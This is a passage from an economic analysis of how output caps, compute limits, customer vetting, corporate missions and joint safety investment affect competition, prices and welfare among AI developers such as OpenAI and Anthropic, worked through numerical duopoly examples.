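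These gains are small because the two products are only moderately close substitutes. Let γ be the coefficient set to 0.5 in the demand equations. Krishna's formula implies that a cap at current sales raises the rival's profit by the fraction γ⁴/[4(1 − γ²)], which is 2% in the running example. If γ were 0.9, it would be 86%. A cap raises prices most where customers can switch easily, because competition was holding prices down there. *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?* (Krishna 1988) finds that a cap at current sales has no effect if the products are complements, meaning that buyers use them together.

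### How far the result carries over

The effect of a cap depends heavily on what happens to the customers the capped firm turns away. Krishna assumes that buyers who get the capped product can resell it at the market-clearing price, so scarcity of one product raises demand for the other. She also considers the opposite case, in which the excluded customers don't turn to the rival. A cap at current sales then has no effect, but a slightly tighter one still raises both firms' prices and profits. In the running example, a cap of 4 would give firm 1 a profit of 14.9 and firm 2 a profit of 15.7.

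The capped firm must also be able to refuse customers. *From Bertrand to Cournot via Kreps and Scheinkman* (Wauthy, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that produce an identical product at no cost and face total demand of 1 − p. Without a cap, competition drives the price to zero. If one firm can sell at most ¾, zero is no longer an equilibrium price, even though that firm has more than enough capacity for half the market. Its rival can raise its price and serve the customers the capped firm turns away.

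This effect disappears if the capped firm has to serve everyone who wants to buy, even if the extra units are expensive to supply. A developer that would rent more computing power in busy periods hasn't capped its output, so its rival has little reason to raise prices.

Other economists have disputed whether export restraints benefit the firms that accept them. *On Why Voluntary Export Restraints Are Voluntary* (Karikari 1991) finds that the benefit depends on whether the goods are strategic substitutes or complements. *Voluntary Import Expansions and Voluntary Export Restraints in an Oligopoly Model* (Bjorksten 1994) lets firms choose their capacity before setting prices and finds that restraints harm the exporting country, contrary to Harris and Krishna. This result fits the running example, where a unilateral cap hurts the developer that adopts it if its rival can respond by increasing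 output.

### Caps compared with safeguards

Krishna also compared export limits with tariffs. Her result carries over to AI because a safeguard with running costs, like a tariff, adds to the cost of every unit a firm sells. If firms compete on price and firm 1 alone adopts a safeguard that costs 1 per unit, its sales fall to 3.82 units and its profit to 11.0. If it instead promised to sell at most 3.82 units, it would earn 14.9, and its rival would earn 16.4 rather than 16.0.

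Buyers would do worse with the cap than with the safeguard. Consumer surplus is 25.4 with the cap and 26.8 with the safeguard, even though the safeguard uses up resources and the cap doesn't. The cap stops firm 1 from taking on more customers when its rival raises its price, so the rival has less reason to hold its price down than it does with the safeguard.

Even if someone refunded the full cost of the safeguard, firm 1 would earn 14.8, slightly less than with the cap. Developers that compete on price therefore have a commercial reason to offer volume limits when regulators ask for safeguards. Deneckere and Kovenock strengthened Krishna's result for identical products by proving that, as long as both firms stay in the market, no cap can reproduce the prices that result from an added cost per unit.

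### Limits on computing power

A developer needs computing power to serve its customers, so a limit on computing power can cap its output. Kreps and Scheinkman showed how capacity limits affect prices in a model where two firms selling identical products first build capacity and then compete on price.

In the pricing stage, each firm knows how much the other can produce. If both capacities are small enough, both firms charge the highest price at which they can sell everything they can make. A lower price would bring no extra sales, and a higher one would lose more in volume than it gained in margin. Capacities are small enough when neither firm's exceeds the quantity it would choose, with free production, if the other sold its full capacity.

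If one firm has built more capacity than it needs to reply to its rival's full capacity, prices fluctuate unpredictably, and the larger firm tends to charge more than its rival. The excess capacity adds to the larger firm's costs without raising its expected revenue. Anticipating this, both firms build the Cournot quantity. For this to be the only outcome, capacity has to cost something, but it can be a small part of total cost.

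The same logic seems to hold for products that are similar but not identical. Yin and Ng (1997) obtained a Cournot-like outcome in a simple model with such products (*Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*). Farahat, Huh and Li found that, under certain conditions, any equilibrium of the two-stage game is also a Cournot equilibrium (*On the relationship between quantity precommitment and Cournot games*). Wauthy regards the question as open because economists have worked out few pricing games that combine capacity limits with differentiated products.

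A joint limit on compute would therefore raise prices even without an agreement about them. If each developer in the running example has capacity for only 3.33 units, both will charge 5 even when they compete on price. Neither can gain customers by charging less, because it has no spare capacity to serve them. An antitrust authority that looked only for coordinated pricing would find none.

When only one developer limits its compute, any reduction in harm is largest before its rival can open new data centers. Suppose two firms each have capacity for 4 units and firm 1 drops to 3.33. Until firm 2 can build more capacity, it keeps selling 4 units, so total output falls by the full 0.67. Once firm 2 has expanded to 4.17, its extra output offsets a quarter of that reduction.

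This assumes the limit covers the computers that serve customers. A limit on compute for training alone could have the opposite effect in the short run, because the developer could use the idle chips to sell more of its existing models.

Kreps and Scheinkman's result also depends, as they warn, on their assumption that when there isn't enough of the cheaper product, the buyers who value it most are served first. Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, concluded that the Cournot outcome is unlikely in such markets. They expect more competition than Cournot predicts, with firms of unequal size and differing prices.

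Whether the Cournot price is stable can depend on which buyers get the lower-priced units. Suppose two firms sell an identical product, total demand is 10 − p, and capacity costs 1 per unit. The Cournot capacity is 3 units each, and both firms charge 4 and take in 12. Now suppose firm 1 raises its price to 5 while firm 2 stays at 4. If the buyers willing to pay the most get firm 2's units, firm 1 can sell only 2 units and takes in 10. If firm 2's units go to buyers at random, half of the buyers willing to pay 5 are left for firm 1, which sells 2.5 units and takes in 12.5. Firm 1 then gains by raising its price, so a price of 4 is not stable even though both firms built the Cournot capacity.

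A difference in costs between firms can also overturn the result. Deneckere and Kovenock found that a firm with lower costs often does best by building a large capacity and pricing its rival out of the market. A developer that pays for expensive safeguards could face such a rival, and limiting its own compute would not protect it.

### Selling only to selected customers

The caps discussed so far affect customers by raising prices. A developer that vets its customers chooses whom to exclude, and it might not raise its price at all.

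In June 2026 the two leading American developers were both restricting access to their newest models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the US government. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reported 20 partners. Anthropic had disabled its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after an export control order on June 12. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, Anthropic said it could offer Mythos 5 to some US organizations again, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

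OpenAI's restriction resembled an export restraint in that a government asked for it and the seller carried it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

Suppose that both firms in the running example turn away the same randomly chosen sixth of their customers and leave the price at 4. Each firm sells 3.33 units, as it would under the joint cap, but earns 13.3 instead of 16, and consumer surplus falls from 24 to 20. Because the firms also earn less, the restriction is not collusive in effect. It is more wasteful than a price rise, however, because excluding people at random removes valuable uses along with trivial ones. Market welfare falls by 9.3 instead of 6, so the harm avoided would have to exceed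 7 per unit to justify the restriction.

The case for vetting is that it can target dangerous customers instead of excluding customers at random. Suppose harm averages 2 per unit, but the excluded sixth of customers cause all of it, or 12 per unit they use. Turning them away raises social welfare from 40 to 46.7. A cap that raises the price to 5 cuts output by the same amount but lowers social welfare to 36.7, because it removes harmless uses as well as harmful ones and leaves most of the dangerous customers' use in place. The developer's ability to tell dangerous customers from harmless ones therefore matters more than how much it withholds.

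Vetting can also exclude people who make others safer. OpenAI said that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default. If a hospital's security team can't get access to a model it would have used to find and repair flaws, patients lose protection. The external harm from that use is negative, so excluding it makes society lose more than the value the buyer would have received.

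Developers can reduce the loss by offering a safer version to everyone else, as Anthropic does with Fable. If the excluded customers in the example could use a public version that preserved three quarters of the market welfare from their purchases, the loss would fall from 9.3 to 2.3. The restriction would then be worthwhile if it prevented more than 1.75 of harm for each unit those customers would have used.

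Selecting customers becomes more like a cartel if the developer uses scarcity to charge them more. By admitting the customers with the most to spend and raising its price, the developer gets the benefits of a cap on output. It gives up revenue if it instead admits customers by how safely they can use the model and charges what it would have charged anyway. The price and the admission criteria are therefore better evidence of whether a restricted release resembles a cartel than the number of customers admitted.

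## Commitments that change what a company pursues

A developer can promise to weigh harm in every decision instead of capping its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated mission and the interests of people the business affects. Each has also given a body outside ordinary shareholder control a say over who sits on its board.

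If such a promise works, it creates a felt cost. Suppose both firms in the running example act as if every unit cost 1 more than it does. They choose the same outputs and prices as they would with a safeguard that costs 1 per unit, but they don't spend the money. Under quantity competition each earns 16.6, compared with 13.0 with the safeguard and 16 with neither. Under price competition the figures are 16, 12 and 14.8. Unlike the safeguard, a shared felt cost of this size is collusive in effect, because it raises both firms' profits while buyers lose as much as they would from the safeguard.

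If the firms share a felt cost of 1.67 under quantity competition, or 2.5 under price competition, they reproduce the cartel outcome exactly. They wouldn't need to discuss prices or output, only to care about harm to the same degree and keep doing so. Maintaining that shared level is harder, because under price competition a firm whose rival has a felt cost of 2.5 could raise its own profit from 16.7 to 18.0 by choosing a felt cost of 0.49 instead.

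### Why a selfish owner might want an unselfish company

An owner who cares only about profit can gain by putting someone with other goals in charge, which economists call strategic delegation. *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) studies managers who care about output as well as profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners write bonus contracts before their managers compete. The paper finds that owners reward managers for an extra sale by more than its marginal profit when firms compete on quantity, and by less when they compete on price.

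The reason is the strategic effect on the rival. Under price competition, this effect offset only a small part of a safeguard's direct cost. A felt cost has no direct cost to offset, so even that small gain can make it profitable.

Suppose the owners publicly choose felt costs f1 and f2, and the managers then set prices. Firm 1's manager maximizes (p1 − f1)q1, and its price settles at:

p1 = 3.33 + 0.533 f1 + 0.133 f2

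The owner still receives the true profit, p1q1. Raising f1 slightly pushes firm 1's price further above the most profitable reply to its rival, which costs the owner 0.533 × 4f1/3 per unit of f1. It also raises the rival's price, which earns the owner 0.133 × 2p1/3 per unit of f1. The two effects balance when f1 is one eighth of p1. When both owners choose this way, the felt cost is 0.45 and each firm charges 3.64.

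Under quantity competition, firm 1's output is:

q1 = 4 − 0.533 f1 + 0.133 f2

A positive felt cost now makes the rival expand, so the owner wants a manager who acts as if each unit cost less to supply than it does. The best felt cost is minus one eighth of q1, which is −0.53 when both owners choose their best felt cost.

| | Felt cost | Output per firm | Price above cost | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
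|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, profit only | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Quantity competition, chosen objectives | −0.53 | 4.21 | 3.68 | 15.5 | 26.6 |
| Price competition, profit only | 0 | 4.44 | 3.33 | 14.8 | 29.6 |
| Price competition, chosen objectives | 0.45 | 4.24 | 3.64 | 15.4 | 27.0 |

Sklivas (1987) reached the same ranking in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*. Delegation moves quantity competitors toward perfect competition and price competitors toward collusion. In the running example, delegation almost erases the difference between the two types of competitors.

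A bonus contract can create a negative felt cost. If a unit costs 4 to supply, a quantity competitor can create a felt cost of −0.53 by basing its manager's bonus about 87% on profit and 13% on revenue. Costs don't reduce revenue, so the manager counts only 3.47 of the 4. A price competitor would have to penalize revenue, which would look odd in a pay contract. A safety mission can have the same effect on prices as that penalty and looks respectable.

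Quantity competitors each have an incentive to adopt the aggressive objective. If only firm 1 does, it becomes the Stackelberg leader described in the previous section and earns 16.07. But if both do, each earns 15.5, less than if neither had. Price competitors do not face this problem. If firm 1 alone chooses its best felt cost, its profit rises by 0.07 and its rival's by 0.53, so the rival has reason to welcome the mission.

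As with caps, the gains are larger when the products are closer substitutes. If the 0.5 in the demand equations were 0.9, chosen felt costs would raise price competitors' profits by 49% instead of 4%.

### Concern for bystanders and concern for customers

So far, the felt cost has represented the weight a company puts on external harm. A socially responsible company may also care about its customers, and economic models of such companies often include a weight on consumer surplus. This weight acts as a negative felt cost, because a firm that values its buyers' gains wants to sell more and charge less.

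When firms compete on quantity, concern for consumers can raise a firm's profit. If firm 1 alone adds 8.6% of consumer surplus to its objective, it produces the Stackelberg leader's output. With any weight up to about 16%, it earns more than it would by pursuing profit alone. When firms compete on price, the same concern leads the rival to cut its prices, which lowers firm 1's profit. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore advertise concern for customers when competing on quantity and concern about harm when competing on price.

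It is hard to predict whether a mission as broad as OpenAI's would raise or lower a firm's output, because "all of humanity" includes both the people who buy AI and the people it harms. Suppose two firms compete on quantity, each selling 4 units, and firm 1 gives both groups the same small weight. One more unit from firm 1 lowers its own price by 1 and its rival's by 0.5, so buyers gain 4 + 2 = 6. Firm 1's profit barely changes, so it will expand output if a unit does less than 6 of external harm and cut output if it does more.

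Society's threshold is 4, because the extra unit also takes 2 from the rival's profit. For harms between 4 and 6, a firm that cares equally about buyers and bystanders increases its sales when it should reduce them, unless it also cares about its rival's profit.

It also matters whether a company counts only the harm from its own products or the harm from all companies' products. If it counts only its own, it treats every lost sale as harm avoided. If it counts total harm and its rival's product is equally dangerous, then under price competition a lost sale avoids only half as much harm on average, because half of the lost sales go to the rival. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow its frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to do so. A company that cares about total harm would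 likely take this position, but so would one that simply feared losing market share.

### When softer competition benefits society

When companies compete on price and choose felt costs of 0.45, total output falls by 0.40 and market welfare by 1.4. Social welfare rises if external harm exceeds about 3.5 per unit, so owners can help bystanders without caring about them. When companies compete on quantity, the aggressive objectives raise output, which benefits society only if external harm is below about 3.8 per unit.

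| | Social welfare, harm of 2 per unit | Social welfare, harm of 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, profit only | 40 | 8 |
| Quantity competition, chosen objectives | 40.8 | 7.1 |
| Price competition, profit only | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Price competition, chosen objectives | 40.9 | 6.9 |

Sincere firms can also make mistakes, usually by restraining themselves too much. Suppose two firms that compete on quantity give full weight to external harm and none to buyers' welfare. If each unit does harm of 2, both firms act as if a unit cost 2 more to produce, and social welfare falls from 40 to 35.8 because they were already selling too little and now sell even less. If the harm is 6, full weight raises social welfare from 8 to 9.0, still below the best attainable level of 10.7.

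The best common felt cost under quantity competition is 1.67 × (h − 4), where h is the harm per unit and 4 is the margin firms earn anyway. At a harm of 6 that is 3.33, so each firm should put a weight of 56% on the harm it does. Under price competition the formula is 1.5 × (h − 3.33), which gives a weight of 67%. If harm is smaller than the margin, the best felt cost is negative, and a mission focused only on safety would reduce output when it should rise. A charter that tells directors to balance several interests therefore makes some economic sense, provided they count the buyers who would go without the product.

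Under price competition, a safety mission can be profitable whether or not the owners are sincere. A firm acting alone can take on a felt cost of up to 0.89 and still earn at least as much as before. At a harm of 2 per unit, it could give the victims 45% of the weight it gives its shareholders without earning less. Under quantity competition, any positive felt cost lowers the firm's profit, so a unilateral safety mission is better evidence that the owners mean it.

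### What rivals can see

Delegation influences rivals only if they know the objective and believe that it will last. Suppose firm 2 expects firm 1 to act on its felt cost of 0.45 and charges 3.64. Firm 1's owner could privately tell the manager to drop the mission and charge 3.41, raising profit from 15.43 to 15.50. If firm 2 suspects this, it will ignore the charter and respond to the price it expects, and both prices will return to 3.33. A secret or easily reversed objective therefore has no strategic value beyond whatever credibility repetition and monitoring provide.

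Bloomfield, in research at the University of Chicago, tested whether it matters that rivals can observe managers' contracts. After a new rule forced public companies to disclose executive pay in detail, large companies in industries that compete on quantity began basing managers' pay partly on revenue, as Fershtman and Judd's theory predicts when rivals can read the contracts. Smaller companies and those that compete on price did not respond this way.

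This supports the theory for quantity competition. It is less useful for assessing the fear that companies adopt soft objectives to keep prices up, because companies competing on price would have no reason to adopt revenue-based pay. If AI developers compete on quantity, the findings also suggest that listing on a stock exchange and disclosing pay could make them more aggressive. However, Fershtman and Judd add that under quantity competition, owners depart less from profit maximization when they are uncertain about costs in advance. This may apply to developers whose computing costs change quickly.

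### How firmly OpenAI and Anthropic are bound

The law on public benefit corporations lets directors decide how much weight to give the public interest. Anthropic thought this form of company insufficient, because it gives directors this discretion without making them accountable to the public. A rival therefore couldn't tell from a company's charter whether its directors give the public interest a lot of weight or none.

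Public benefit corporations face few outside checks on their missions. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* describes the rules in Delaware, where both companies are incorporated. A company must report on its mission at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to confirm the report. Shareholders can sue over a neglected mission if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. In the pricing example, however, shareholders profit when a company quietly drops its mission, so they cannot be relied on to enforce it.

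OpenAI's 2025 certificate of incorporation, according to CNA, requires the board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Read literally, this unusually specific rule is far stronger than a requirement to balance the two. But it doesn't specify how the board should weigh the benefits customers lose against the harm others avoid.

OpenAI's structure gives others some power to enforce the rule. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, in which it holds a 26% stake. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, which makes them harder to drop than an internal policy.

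But most of the people who would use these powers have duties to both the foundation and the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the commercial board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. Management also makes the first decision about releases. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's own procedures, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

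Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company's performance. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and nominates a fourth, who can't take office or be dismissed without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. This qualifies the claim, often made, that the trust controls a majority of the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the outlet that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

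Anthropic's founders have the stronger position. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share, which carries no right to profits. They own other stock but have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They therefore gain less from softer competition than the profit-seeking owner in the theory, so strategic delegation is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's mission than it would be at a company whose controlling owners keep their profits. The arrangement also protects the mission from outside investors, but makes it depend heavily on the seven founders continuing to believe in it.

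Both companies have also left ways to change course. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examined a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors dismiss the trust. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had given similar guardians power within a profit-seeking company, and the paper argues that these guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Anthropic has since rewritten its share structure for its stock market listing in November 2026. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

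Such an escape route may be sensible protection against bad guardians. It also weakens the commitment, because a rival setting prices has to consider who could abandon the mission and what they would gain.

Companies have also changed the wording of their missions. OpenAI once aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, notes that the version in the company's tax filing for 2024 omits that word. Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," but Willison (2026) found different wording in later versions. The current one refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's change seems minor, and neither change shows that managers began to treat harm differently, but a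 rival could hardly rely on either text staying the same.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. If she is right, their missions add almost nothing to the costs they weigh when making decisions. The missions would then do little to raise prices, which is the concern of antitrust authorities, or to protect bystanders, which is the concern of safety advocates.

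That conclusion may go too far. In late September 2026, for example, OpenAI scrapped a planned model release over security concerns, giving up potential sales. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same to avoid lawsuits or regulation, so the decision doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives to safety apart from profit. A restriction that reduced profits and stayed in place after the legal and reputational risks had passed would be better evidence. Anthropic's warning to investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities is weaker evidence than OpenAI's decision, because companies routinely list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

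## Commitments that make the product safer for its buyers

A company with a mission is supposed to weigh harm that it doesn't pay for, but some safety work, such as a monitor that stops an agent from damaging files, benefits the customer directly. If customers can tell which product is safer, they will pay more for it, and developers will compete on safety as they do on speed or accuracy. Developers in such a market would raise their profits by agreeing to provide less safety. The models below assume that AI buyers will pay something for safety.

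### What a safer product is worth

Suppose firm 1 in the running example makes its product safer, so that buyers would pay 1 more for each unit. The analysis is the same whether they value safety for its own sake or expect to lose 1 less to accidents. The table shows who gains and who loses, using the rates that apply to a small improvement.

| Change per 1 added to buyers' valuation of firm 1's product | Quantity competition | Price competition |
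|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | +4.27 | +4.15 |
| Firm 2's profit | −1.07 | −1.19 |
| Joint profits | +3.20 | +2.96 |
| Consumer surplus | +2.40 | +2.96 |
| Market welfare | +5.60 | +5.93 |

If a safeguard makes each unit worth 1 more to buyers, Firm 1's margin rises by as much as it would fall if the safeguard added 1 to the cost of each unit. A monitor that costs 1 per unit and is worth 1 to buyers therefore leaves the firm's profit unchanged. If buyers value a safeguard at more than it costs to run, the developer has a reason to adopt it even if it has promised the public nothing.

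When Firm 1 makes its product safer, Firm 2 loses profit because some of its customers switch. Firm 1 ignores this loss when it decides alone, but it also ignores the larger gain to buyers, so it has too little incentive to improve safety. If the two firms decided together, they would count Firm 2's loss but still ignore the buyers' gain, and would therefore have even less incentive.

### Agreeing to do less

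To see how much safety each arrangement produces, suppose a firm must spend 2.5s² to make each unit of its product worth s more to buyers. This cost doesn't depend on sales, like the cost of testing or safety training before release. The firms first choose their safety effort s, then compete for customers.

Under quantity competition, each firm raises its effort, s, until the next improvement costs as much as it brings in. This happens when 5s = 0.427(10 + s), which gives an effort of 0.93. If the firms set effort jointly, the coefficient falls from 0.427 to 0.32 and effort falls to 0.68. Profits in the table are net of the cost of effort.

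| | Safety effort | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, effort set jointly | 0.68 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 61.6 |
| Quantity competition, effort set separately | 0.93 | 16.9 | 28.7 | 62.6 |
| Quantity competition, best effort for market welfare | 1.26 | 16.3 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| Price competition, effort set jointly | 0.63 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 65.0 |
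| Price competition, effort set separately | 0.90 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 66.4 |
| Price competition, best effort for market welfare | 1.34 | 14.5 | 38.1 | 67.2 |

When firms decide together how much effort to put into safety, the effect is collusive, even though they never discuss prices or output. A joint promise to put in more effort than they would under competition would help buyers but reduce profits, so firms that care only about profit wouldn't make it.

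The effect on bystanders depends on whom the safety work protects. If it protects only buyers, a safer product sells better, and the extra sales do more harm to bystanders. An agreement to do less safety work then raises social welfare if that harm exceeds 5.0 per unit under quantity competition, or 5.7 under price competition. If the same work also protects bystanders, the agreement raises the harm each unit does to them.

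In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Among other things, the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

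This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. Unlike the buyers in the running example, car buyers got only part of the benefit of cleaner exhaust, and the rest went to other people who breathe the air. The agreement therefore made the cars worse and protected bystanders less, without the fall in sales that might have justified it. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including standardizing the shape of the AdBlue filler neck. AI developers could likewise agree on a common format for reporting accidents without agreeing on how many to prevent.

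### When joint work produces more safety

The carmakers' agreement restricted what each company did with its own technology. Joint research is different if one firm's discoveries also improve its rival's product. Suppose that when firm 1 raises the value of its own product by 1, the value of firm 2's product rises by σ. Under quantity competition, firm 1's gain is then 4.27 − 1.07σ, because a better rival takes some of its customers. The two firms' joint gain is 3.2(1 + σ), which is larger than firm 1's gain if σ exceeds 25%. Above that level, firms that choose their effort together will make more effort than firms that choose separately. Under price competition the threshold is 29%.

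d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published the classic model of such spillovers in 1988. Their two firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, and cooperation increases research if more than half of the benefit spills over. The threshold in the running example is lower because the products are less similar, so a firm loses fewer customers when its rival improves.

When firms compete on quantity and the spillover is 50%, deciding effort jointly raises it from 0.84 to 1.12. Each firm's profit rises from 18.5 to 18.7, and consumer surplus rises from 30.4 to 32.8. The agreement raises profits but is not collusive in effect, because buyers also gain.

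Firms can also share their findings while setting their research budgets separately. If they share everything, each firm cuts its research effort from 0.93 to 0.73, since its rival gets the full benefit. But each product improves by the sum of the two efforts, 1.47, so buyers are better off than they would be without sharing. A fall in safety spending after developers start sharing research is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

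Spillovers vary by type of safety work. A method for detecting deceptive behavior in language models may work on every developer's models, while a repair to one company's file-handling tool helps no other developer. A shared reputation can also create a spillover. If one company's agent empties a client's bank account, customers may trust every company's agents less, so preventing the accident would have protected rivals' sales too. But if customers blame only that company and move to a competitor, the accident helps the competitor, and there is no such spillover.

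The argument so far assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, studies firms whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. Such a firm has reason to maintain quality if it would lose profitable sales later by lowering it. That requires a price premium, which Kranton shows competition for customers can eliminate. Industry associations that set standards and punish members who break them may then be needed to keep quality high.

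In the running example, suppose buyers can't observe safety effort and a firm earns no reputation for it. Both firms then spend nothing on safety, and under quantity competition each earns 16. If an outside body could verify an effort of 0.93 and certify it to buyers, each firm would earn 16.9 and consumer surplus would rise from 24 to 28.7. If the certifier can't measure safety, however, the firms could charge more for a certified product without doing the safety work.

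Firms could instead coordinate prices or output and leave safety to each company. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) analyzes this for environmental quality that consumers value. In its model, firms invest in quality before they choose output or prices. Coordinating output or prices raises investment, because a higher margin makes winning each customer more valuable. Consumers may even gain if the products are sufficiently close substitutes and investment is relatively cheap. In the same model, coordinating the investments themselves lowers investment and harms consumers.

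The conditions for a consumer gain are demanding, as the running example shows. If firms that compete on quantity fix output jointly but choose safety effort separately, effort rises from 0.93 to 1.11. Consumer surplus still falls from 28.7 to 20.6, because buyers pay the cartel's price for the better product. Buyers would gain only if safety effort cost less than about a sixth of what the example assumes, in which case the firms would invest so heavily that their products more than doubled in value. An antitrust authority should therefore be skeptical of a price agreement whose defenders say that it pays for safety.

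### A model provider and its business customers

Many people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. These companies may bear the losses from accidents that both they and the developer can work to prevent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells several competing firms access to its model. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that gives customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies' reputations suffer, but the provider can charge more for a model that causes fewer such accidents.

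The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms then decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete on quantity. At each step, everyone anticipates the later ones.

Tsoy borrows the relation between training and accidents from research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows. A firm's cost per unit is:

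c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of examples the firm collects for safety training, and n is the provider's number, including an allowance for the safety the model starts with. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general-purpose data is less relevant to each firm's work. The b term is the avoidable cost of accidents, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. The a term covers everything that further training can't remove.

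If an example costs the firm λ, the firm adds data until its total, k + n^ρ, reaches:

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The important term is A, the profit a firm gains when its cost per unit falls by 1. With two firms and the demand equations used here, Tsoy's formulas give 4.27 for A. The corresponding gain is 3.2 for the industry and 5.6 for market welfare, as in the first table. If β is 1, the firms use 15% more safety data than would maximize industry profit and 13% less than would maximize market welfare.

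Competing firms always invest more than the industry-profit optimum, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. They also exceed the market-welfare optimum if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of firms and γ is the coefficient set to 0.5 in the demand equations. Two firms can never meet this condition. It requires at least eight firms when γ is 0.5 and at least three when γ is 0.9. Competition can therefore raise safety spending above the market-welfare optimum when many firms sell nearly the same product.

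This result concerns ordinary accidents, since Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always justify more investment. When accidents fall, the firms can supply their products more cheaply, so they sell more, and each sale exposes consumers to harm that training cannot prevent.

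### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's training helps every firm that uses its model, so the return grows with the number of customers. But the provider pays for the training before negotiating its fees, and each firm keeps part of the benefit. If ρ is one half, firms pay by subscription, and the provider has the bargaining power to capture half the benefit, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

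This shortfall doesn't make the final products less safe as long as the firms also do some training of their own, because they make up the difference. But each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them, so they would collectively gain by paying the provider to do more. An agreement among customers to fund a developer's safety work could therefore raise profits without reducing safety, unlike the agreement to limit effort.

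Minimum safety levels also work fairly well in this model. A regulator's minimum for the finished products changes nothing if the firms already meet it. A higher minimum increases total safety, and the provider's own investment either rises or stays the same. A minimum for the provider alone may lead firms to do less training, but total safety doesn't fall. But very strict rules can reduce profits so much that firms stop using the provider's model or the provider leaves the market.

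If the regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and safety investment stays the same.

The model is less informative about competition between AI developers. Tsoy's extension to several providers pairs each customer with a provider before anyone invests in safety. Competition then lowers fees but leaves investment unchanged. In this setup, a developer cannot win customers by offering a safer AI model, which is how the two firms compete in the running example.

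### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), however, find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety level can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule, if it binds only the specialist who adapts a general-purpose AI model for a particular use. In their analysis, the general-purpose developer improves the AI model before the specialist adapts it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's performance and safety.

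In their simplest example, two companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5, and earns 0.1875 from safety after costs.

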